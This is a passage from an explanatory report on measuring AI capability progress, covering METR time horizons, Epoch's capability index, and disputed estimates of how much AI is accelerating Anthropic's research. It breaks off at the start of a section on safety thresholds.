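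The work tasks change over time, as benchmarks do. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that the best models have mastered lowers those models' averages.

Another test of professional work, GDPx, reversed the order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two models on the test's 206 tasks, which cover fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it was weak at software engineering. Both results are compatible with a near tie in general capability, since each model may be better at different work. A difference of a point or two in ECI gives an employer little help in choosing between them, and a trial on the employer's own tasks would be more informative.

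## Scales based on human working time

An ECI of 150 means only that a model is level with GPT-5. METR's time horizon is meant to be understandable without knowing any of the models, because it is measured in the time skilled people need for a task. METR predicts that a model with a two-hour time horizon will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself usually works several times faster than the person.

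### From human times to a horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that two people complete in one hour and four hours counts as a two-hour task.

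Each AI model attempts every task several times. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to the results, which can be written as

$$P=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter IRT formula with $\ln h$ as the ability and $\ln t$ as the difficulty, except that human times fix the difficulties in advance and the slope varies by model instead of by item.

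Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at 8-hour tasks. Its log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to −1.39, a drop of 2.77. The natural logarithm of the human time rises by $\ln 16$, also 2.77, so $\beta$ is 1. The log-odds are zero at 2 hours, halfway between 30 minutes and 8 hours on the logarithmic scale, so the model's time horizon $h$ is 2 hours. Real results don't fall exactly on such a curve, so METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

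A model with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR fits each model separately, so a new model's results can't change an old model's horizon, though changes to the tasks or their human times can. In the ECI, a new model's results can change an old model's score.

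### The original study and version 1.1

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a new set of short tasks. They found that leading models such as o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They projected that if the results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long tasks within five years.

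In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1, with 73 new tasks and 15 fewer old ones, for a total of 228. It also moved to different testing software, which by its analysis explains only a small part of the changes in this table:

| Model | Horizon, original tasks | Horizon, version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
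| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR measured a larger gap between the same models on its new tasks than on its original ones. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 34 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the original tasks (5.1 doublings) and 89 times on the new ones (6.5 doublings). For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time was 165 days on the original tasks and 131 days on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

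METR reran only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it used the old estimates in the new trend line without converting them. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at 196 days, but that figure combines results from two versions of the test. If the new tasks would have lowered the oldest models' horizons as much as they lowered GPT-4's, the true trend on version 1.1 is steeper.

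### Running out of long tasks

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the model had nearly saturated the tasks. Only 31 of them take people 8 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. Since May 2026, METR has marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

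When a model succeeds at most of the tasks, its horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR showed this by counting Opus 4.6 as successful on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the occasional failures on these very easy tasks made the curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

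A mistake in METR's calculation had a similar effect. Until March 2026, the fitting program penalized steep curves, and removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35%.

A few tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from a handful of RE-Bench tasks, which involve optimizing machine-learning code. METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how few long tasks the suite has, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is good at optimization generally. The lower figure is still within the original estimate's confidence interval.

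Extending the scale to weeks or months is also difficult because it is unclear which tasks would represent work of that length. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points out that all its tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human work requires collaboration. Combining short tasks would not solve the problem. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work.

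### Whose hours

The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to the specific task. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knew the project would probably be faster, so a two-hour horizon does not cover everything that such an employee does in two hours.

Individual times also vary widely. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. If the errors are independent, averaging four attempts narrows this to a factor of about 1.6. When METR has no usable time, it relies on an estimate by an expert or researcher, and 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

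Because of these errors, the longest tasks are probably somewhat shorter than METR estimates. The largest values in any list of noisy measurements are more likely to be too high than too low. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed. Counting those attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, the opposite direction from METR's correction.

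The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations, as one would expect if the errors are similar for short and long tasks. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the ratios between models stay the same. But if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, the longest tasks would take typical professionals longer than METR's figures suggest, and horizons would be growing faster than measured. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

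Timing people is also slow and expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) criticizes METR's approach for needing a new human study for each benchmark, and proposes predicting human times from AI models' performance. This would make it easier to add benchmarks, but the unit would no longer be independent of the models. For example, the method could overestimate the human time for an unusual new task that is hard for AI but easy for people.

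### Equal multiples, unequal steps

Charts of time horizons normally use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether those steps are equally hard for AI. They used the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, then compared these estimates with the human times.

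Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole range, but difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon on tasks of every length. Nguyen and Fithian's method, which allows for this plateau, predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did. Some of its horizon estimates for models in the 2-to-15-minute range fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

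Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong. This agreement depends on difficulty being roughly linear in the logarithm of human time over most of the range, which may not hold for tasks longer than 30 hours.

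*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. This objection applies to human working time too, but each point on that scale still has a meaning of its own. If a horizon has really gone from one hour to two, models now succeed half the time at tasks that take people two hours rather than one, whether or not that is as much progress as going from two hours to four.

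### Higher success rates

Half the time is not reliable enough for most work. METR's formula gives the horizon for any other success rate $p$:

$$h_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the worked example, with $h$ at 2 hours and $\beta$ at 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes and the 99% horizon is 73 seconds. The gap between horizons is wider when the curve is shallower. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about one hour, and some other reasonable curves would double the 80% figure.

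*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers another pattern, in which a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. A two-hour 50% horizon would then work like a half-life, with success falling to 25% at four hours and 12.5% at six. The 80% horizon would be 39 minutes and the 99% horizon about 1.7 minutes. Both curves agree at 50%, so an employer can't tell from the 50% horizon alone which of them describes the model's reliability on short tasks.

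METR does not publish 99% horizons. It estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each band of task lengths, and that far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty. If a broken scoring program made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes additional tasks, some of them more open-ended, that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgment than at coding.

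In one of the new tasks, models designed an AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR chose tasks like these because they bear on how far AI could automate AI research, which it also examined that month in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

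Time horizons are hard to measure for tasks that require judgment. METR can time a person designing an evaluation, but no program can check whether a model's design counts as a success. Raters have to decide, and the result depends on their standard. If a design must be "useful to METR", the models fail, while a lower standard might give them a horizon of many hours. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

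Kinniment and colleagues include appendices on estimating difficulty, on diagnostics for the time horizon, and on modelling another index, MCI. A second index is useful when the suite includes tasks whose human time is unknown or predicts AI success poorly. METR had already run into poor prediction with video understanding, where Nguyen and Fithian report that its human times had little relation to whether models succeeded.

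### From the Epoch scale to hours

Ho and colleagues used METR's original horizons to give their own capability scale a more intuitive meaning. They took about 60% of the models in METR's data, fitted a straight line between each model's capability $C$ and the logarithm of its horizon, and used the other 40% as a check. The line explained 85% of the variation ($R^2=0.85$) and gives

$$\text{horizon}=\exp(3.69\,C-4.58)$$

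The results make sense if the horizon is in minutes:

| Model | Capability $C$ | Horizon from the formula | METR's original estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

The formula gets the broad progression right but can be off by a factor of two for a single model.

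Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gain 0.55 units of capability a year. By their formula, this multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, so the horizon doubles every 4.1 months. A footnote in their paper agrees, giving about 4 months, but the main text gives about 5, which corresponds to 0.45 units a year, the bottom of their 95% confidence interval.

Because the conversion is exponential, small differences in capability become large differences in hours. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as in the ECI, the horizon doubles every 4.5 points. The two scores that Epoch AI's writers have given GPT-6 Astra, 166 and 169, would then convert to about 36 and 57 hours. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the models that Ho and colleagues used to fit the line, and beyond METR's longest tasks.

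The correlation shows that neither scale is merely a product of its method, since an ECI built from benchmark averages, without human times, puts models in roughly the same places as a suite of timed tasks. But, as with the correlations between benchmarks, an $R^2$ of 0.85 is less impressive when the models were released over several years. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a single set of science questions, predicted the horizons with an $R^2$ of 0.75.

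Both scales also underrepresent messy work. METR built its original suite from well-specified tasks that a program can score, and most of the benchmarks in the ECI have definite right answers. Developers can train models most easily on this kind of work, by rewarding correct results. If that training improves performance on such tasks more than on messier work, the scales will agree with each other, but both will overstate progress on the messier work.

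Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this has happened. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its models on real internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from extrapolating, and some from how each company chose its tasks and judged success. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so a factor of 33 is compatible with its measurements of software tasks. But such a difference means that a horizon measured on one kind of work can't simply be applied to another, even though both are in hours.

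## Measuring whether progress has sped up

### Rates need equal units

To rank two models, a scale only has to put them in the right order. To show that progress has sped up, it has to measure two gains correctly, and the later gain lies higher up the scale than the earlier one. Suppose the best models scored $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ at times $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$. The usual summary of acceleration is the slope ratio, the later rate of improvement divided by the earlier rate:

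$$r=\frac{(y_3-y_2)/(t_3-t_2)}{(y_2-y_1)/(t_2-t_1)}$$

Moving the scale's zero or resizing all its units by the same factor doesn't change $r$, so it doesn't matter that the ECI puts GPT-5 at 150. Stretching only part of the scale does change $r$.

Three models released a year apart might score 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% on one benchmark. With a slope of 1, the ECI's formula converts these scores into gains of 1.67 and 2.09 units, so progress looks 25% faster in the second year. But the formula's S-shaped curve implies a particular spread of question difficulties. A bell curve of difficulties would also fit the three scores perfectly, but capability would then rise by exactly one standard deviation each year, so progress would be steady.

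Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem, because most models then have some scores near the middle of a curve, where the assumption matters least. But the problem remains for the best models, whose estimated capabilities still depend on a few hard benchmarks. These models are also the newest, so stretching near the top of the scale looks the same as a recent speed-up in progress.

Whether time horizons show a speed-up also depends on the scale. A horizon that doubles every seven months rises faster and faster in hours but steadily on a logarithmic scale, so analysts fit trends to its logarithm. *METR Time Horizons* describes growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, which is a speed-up even on a logarithmic scale. Part of it may arise because task length doesn't track difficulty evenly. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost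 equally hard for AI. The horizons of leading models passed through that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and would have done so quickly even if the models' ability was growing steadily.

### Bends, jumps and breakpoints

Analysts usually look for acceleration by fitting a line that can change at some date $\tau$, called the breakpoint:

$$y=a+bt+s\,[t\ge\tau]+c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)$$

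Here $b$ is the original yearly gain, $s$ is a one-off jump at the breakpoint (the bracket equals 1 from that date on and 0 before it), and $c$ is the change in the yearly gain. The slope ratio is $(b+c)/b$.

If the analyst leaves out $s$, a jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose models gain 15 points a year throughout, apart from a single jump of 7 points. A year after the jump, they are 22 points above their old level, so the slope ratio appears to be about 1.5. After two years they are 37 points above it, and the apparent ratio has fallen to about 1.2. If the rate had doubled, the ratio would stay at 2, so the analyst needs results from later models to distinguish a jump from a faster trend.

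The choice of breakpoint matters too. Epoch AI publishes the ECI scores of the models that held the record when they came out, which show how much. In this table, each rate comes from a straight line between two models:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before, from o1-mini (September 2024) | Points a year after, to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 1.0 |
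| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 1.4 |

GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5. Moving the breakpoint by two months therefore shifts a nearly flat stretch from the later period to the earlier one, which produces an apparent acceleration of 40%. Fitting lines to all the models would reduce this effect, but an analyst who tries many breakpoints and reports the one with the largest acceleration will still find accelerations too often.

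Ho and colleagues used simulated histories of AI progress to test how soon their version of the scale could reveal an acceleration. With moderate noise, they could detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. But false positives averaged 38%, so an early detection is better treated as a reason to look closer than as a finding. In the real data, they found a break in 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast as before.

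The study's single trend line for the best models, equivalent to about 13 ECI points a year, is good enough for a rough forecast but does not show that break.

### The arrival of reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more broadly in April, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2. For the mathematics index, the researchers fitted an IRT model to answers on individual questions rather than to benchmark averages.

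They compared eight kinds of curve. The simplest was one straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, $y=a+b/(t_0-t)$, which goes to infinity at the date $t_0$. Others included an exponential, a line with one bend, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models. A more flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better, so they judged each curve by its forecasts. They fitted it to the models released up to some date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated this.

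They also checked whether the results depended on which models they counted. If companies start releasing models more often, the later part of a series of record scores has more points, which can influence the fit. One of their four versions of the data therefore filled in daily values between records. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several accelerating curves forecast almost as well on individual measures, so the test supports a speed-up but not a precise rate. It also can't show that the pace will keep increasing.

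WeirdML V2 was the exception, where a single straight line forecast best. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have focused less on this kind of restricted task in recent training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real change. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, the kinds of checkable work that are easiest to train for.

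On the ECI, the record for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, against 6 for other models. This ratio of 2.3 is uncertain because the early scores are uncertain. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. A line from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the last record-holder without reasoning, rises by 8.6 points a year if GPT-4's true score is at the bottom of that interval and by 3.9 if it is at the top. Dividing 14 by these rates gives ratios of 1.6 and 3.6.

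The overall record could speed up without either group of models speeding up, because the frontier began improving at the faster group's rate once that group took the lead. The same thing can happen to total revenue when companies grow at different speeds. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) used revenue as a separate gauge of progress. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing by 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic by 10, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic made up more of it.

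The cause of a speed-up also affects how long it might last. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. The post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share.

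### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI, includes models and test results that aren't public. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, described an analysis of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Using so many benchmarks should reduce the influence of any one. But few were hard enough to measure a model as strong as Mythos Preview, and there was little overlap with public data.

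Anthropic found that its models had begun to improve faster, with a slope after the breakpoint 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on the breakpoint chosen. A wide range is to be expected because the newest model is the hardest to measure. A late breakpoint leaves few models after it, so an error in the newest model's score can greatly change the later slope. All of the ratios are above 1, but they come from the same scores, so they aren't independent confirmations that progress sped up.

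In September, the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported an AECI of 161.98, with an interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Anthropic interpreted the recent results as a one-time upward shift. June's Mythos 5 scored 159.46 on the same refitted index, 2.5 points lower.

A gain of 2.5 points in about three months is closer to Anthropic's older pace than to the faster one that METR later estimated. The older pace of roughly 15 points a year would add about 4 points in that time, and the faster pace of 29 would add about 7. Both expected scores fall within the new score's published interval, so one more model is not enough to show whether the trend has changed.

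Later estimates tended to show a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 times from a system card for a Haiku model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Adding newer unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9.

### METR's assessment

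That last figure comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They could see test results for unreleased models but did not test those models themselves.

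Including unreleased models gives a more complete record of progress, but they have no release dates, so METR dated models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. This avoids mistaking a change in launch schedules for a change in progress. For example, if Anthropic finished a model in March and held it back until June, a chart based on launch dates would show the model's capabilities three months late.

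METR's main results were these:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025 compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, using other evidence too | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The earlier period began in March 2024. A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two years at its earlier pace. METR limits this conclusion to well-specified tasks and considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain.

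*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the 95% interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, not the choice of models. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the same assumption that turned steady progress into a speed-up in the three-model example. Most of the alternative distributions fitted the data about equally well. Whether the estimated acceleration is negligible or close to a tripling therefore depends partly on a choice of distribution that the scores cannot determine.

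METR based its overall judgment on both the AECI and internal evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The unpublished evidence could justify more confidence than the AECI does alone, but outsiders can't tell how much.

### Anthropic alone or the whole field

METR offers two explanations for why the ratio falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is only a correction. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Competitors' earlier scores would then exaggerate how quickly ability was growing before October 2025, and the lower ratio would understate the acceleration.

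The public ECI has a similar gap, although its numbers are not interchangeable with the AECI's. These rates again use straight lines between models, starting from Claude 3 Opus, which held the record in early 2024 with 126.5 points:

| | Best model around October 2025 | Best model in June 2026 | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer | 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 14.8 | 18.2 | 1.2 |
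| Anthropic | 146.9 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |

Both rows have the same start and end, and they differ only because Anthropic's best model was 3.4 points behind in the middle. Part of Anthropic's later speed was therefore catching up, which counts as acceleration for the company but not for the field. METR likewise acknowledges that an unusually slow period before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger.

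An error in the score of a model at the breakpoint has an especially large effect on the ratio, because it changes the two slopes in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score has a 90% interval of 145.2 to 148.3. Using the top of that interval cuts Anthropic's ratio from 1.7 to 1.5, and using the bottom raises it to 2.1. If Anthropic's older models were tested with weaker tools or prompts than its newer ones, the true uncertainty is larger.

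Comparing developers also helps to check whether the scale exaggerates progress at higher scores. If a point above 150 represented a smaller gain in capability than a point below it, OpenAI and Anthropic should show a similar acceleration after reaching 150. OpenAI's models rose from 137 to 150 at 14.8 points a year, then from 150 to 162 at 16.5, which is 1.1 times as fast. Anthropic's rose from 134 to 150 at 14.4 points a year, then from 150 to 162 at 23.2, which is 1.6 times as fast.

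A stretched scale therefore seems unlikely to explain most of Anthropic's faster progress on the public index. The comparison could still be misleading if the benchmarks that distinguish models above 150 favor tasks Anthropic's models are good at. Epoch AI's analysis of "Claudiness" found such a pattern in office work and computer use.

### One jump or a lasting change

The choice of end model affects the estimated speed-up as much as the choice of model at the breakpoint. Fable 5 is in the same class as Mythos, which was a step up from Anthropic's Opus models. If the same calculation for Anthropic ends with Opus 5 (released in July, with a score of 161.6) instead of Fable 5, the later rate is 17.5 points a year and the factor falls from 1.6 to 1.2. This supports the view that Mythos brought a jump in the level of capability and a smaller change in the pace of progress.

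Mowshowitz considers a one-time jump a valid reading of the public models alone but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. METR also found that the unreleased models made a lasting increase in the rate of progress more plausible. If there had been only a jump, models after Mythos would have improved at the old rate from a higher starting point. According to the data METR saw, they continued to improve faster than the old rate.

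A jump and a faster trend can also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart and accepted that a jump alone did not fit the data. But a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fit quite well. This implies a smaller lasting change than METR's main estimate, because the jump accounts for part of the increase. Few models have come out since the jump, so it is hard to judge how much of the increase is due to the jump and how much to the faster trend.

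Some of those models may not be independent evidence either. Two unreleased models on the chart have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay thinks they are different versions of the same pretrained models. If so, a statistical fit that counts each version separately would overstate the evidence for the new trend.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

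A higher rate of progress on the AECI does not show what caused it. METR tentatively judges that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share and that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

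AI could speed up research without replacing researchers. One employee told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but with AI they now tried many more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that this might change.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows why a 12-fold increase in personal speed could be compatible with a doubling in the company's pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its redacted evidence.

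The argument uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. The growth rates of these two factors add together. Suppose better methods account for a share $s$ of normal progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double overall progress, methods then have to improve faster by a factor of

$$k=1+\frac{1}{s}$$

$k$ is 3 if methods provide half of normal progress, and 2.5 if they provide two thirds. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, but allows for one as low as 2 because METR's figures are uncertain.

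Better methods come from both researchers' work and the compute used to test their ideas. If these contribute equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labor, so improving 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra suggests that AI may now have to multiply researchers' work by about 10. This estimate is close to the employees' guess, but both are too rough for the agreement to be strong confirmation.

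Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to giving AI most of the credit. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can run more experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster. Tadepalli uses the formula

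$$\text{software progress}\propto(\text{labor})^{0.55}\times(\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

If R&D compute stays fixed, AI has to multiply labor by 3.5 to double software progress. If R&D compute grows in proportion to labor, doubling both is enough. In the second case, labor accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% covers both labor and compute, about 44% comes directly from AI's contribution to labor, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

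The disagreement is partly about what it means to attribute progress to AI. If Anthropic expanded its experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, then most of the extra progress would not have happened without AI, and much of it would not have happened without the extra computing power. The percentages can therefore add up to more than 100% if they measure how much progress would have been lost without each cause. The distinction matters for policy, since Tadepalli argues that a large role for experiments strengthens the case for regulating R&D compute.

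### Evidence the public cannot check

METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but let it state its main conclusions. The redacted material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders can fit new trend lines to the scores on METR's published chart, as dprkay did, but they can't recompute those scores from the benchmark results or check the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

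Anthropic said it wanted to avoid giving other developers information that could speed them up. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, said that AI is accelerating the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much." McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

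METR's independence makes its account somewhat more credible. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

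Anthropic's own published account, a 186-page risk report released in August and covering February to July, had been more cautious. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that report, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had become saturated. The company therefore has to rely more on trends and employees' judgments, which are harder to interpret.

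The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the private version also called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The available measurements are not nearly precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

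METR (2026) had raised a related problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a small survey of employees and counted one missing answer as a negative. It also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

By November the remaining disagreement was about how far that acceleration had gone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reads METR's results as showing that Anthropic has now passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Anthropic's stock-market filing said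 only that the company "may imminently meet" that threshold.

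## Using cross-generation measures in safety thresholds

Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research depends on comparing two rates of progress, which is one of the hardest comparisons to make. Many thresholds in laws and company policies need less:

| Threshold | Where it appears | What has to be compared |
|---|---|---|
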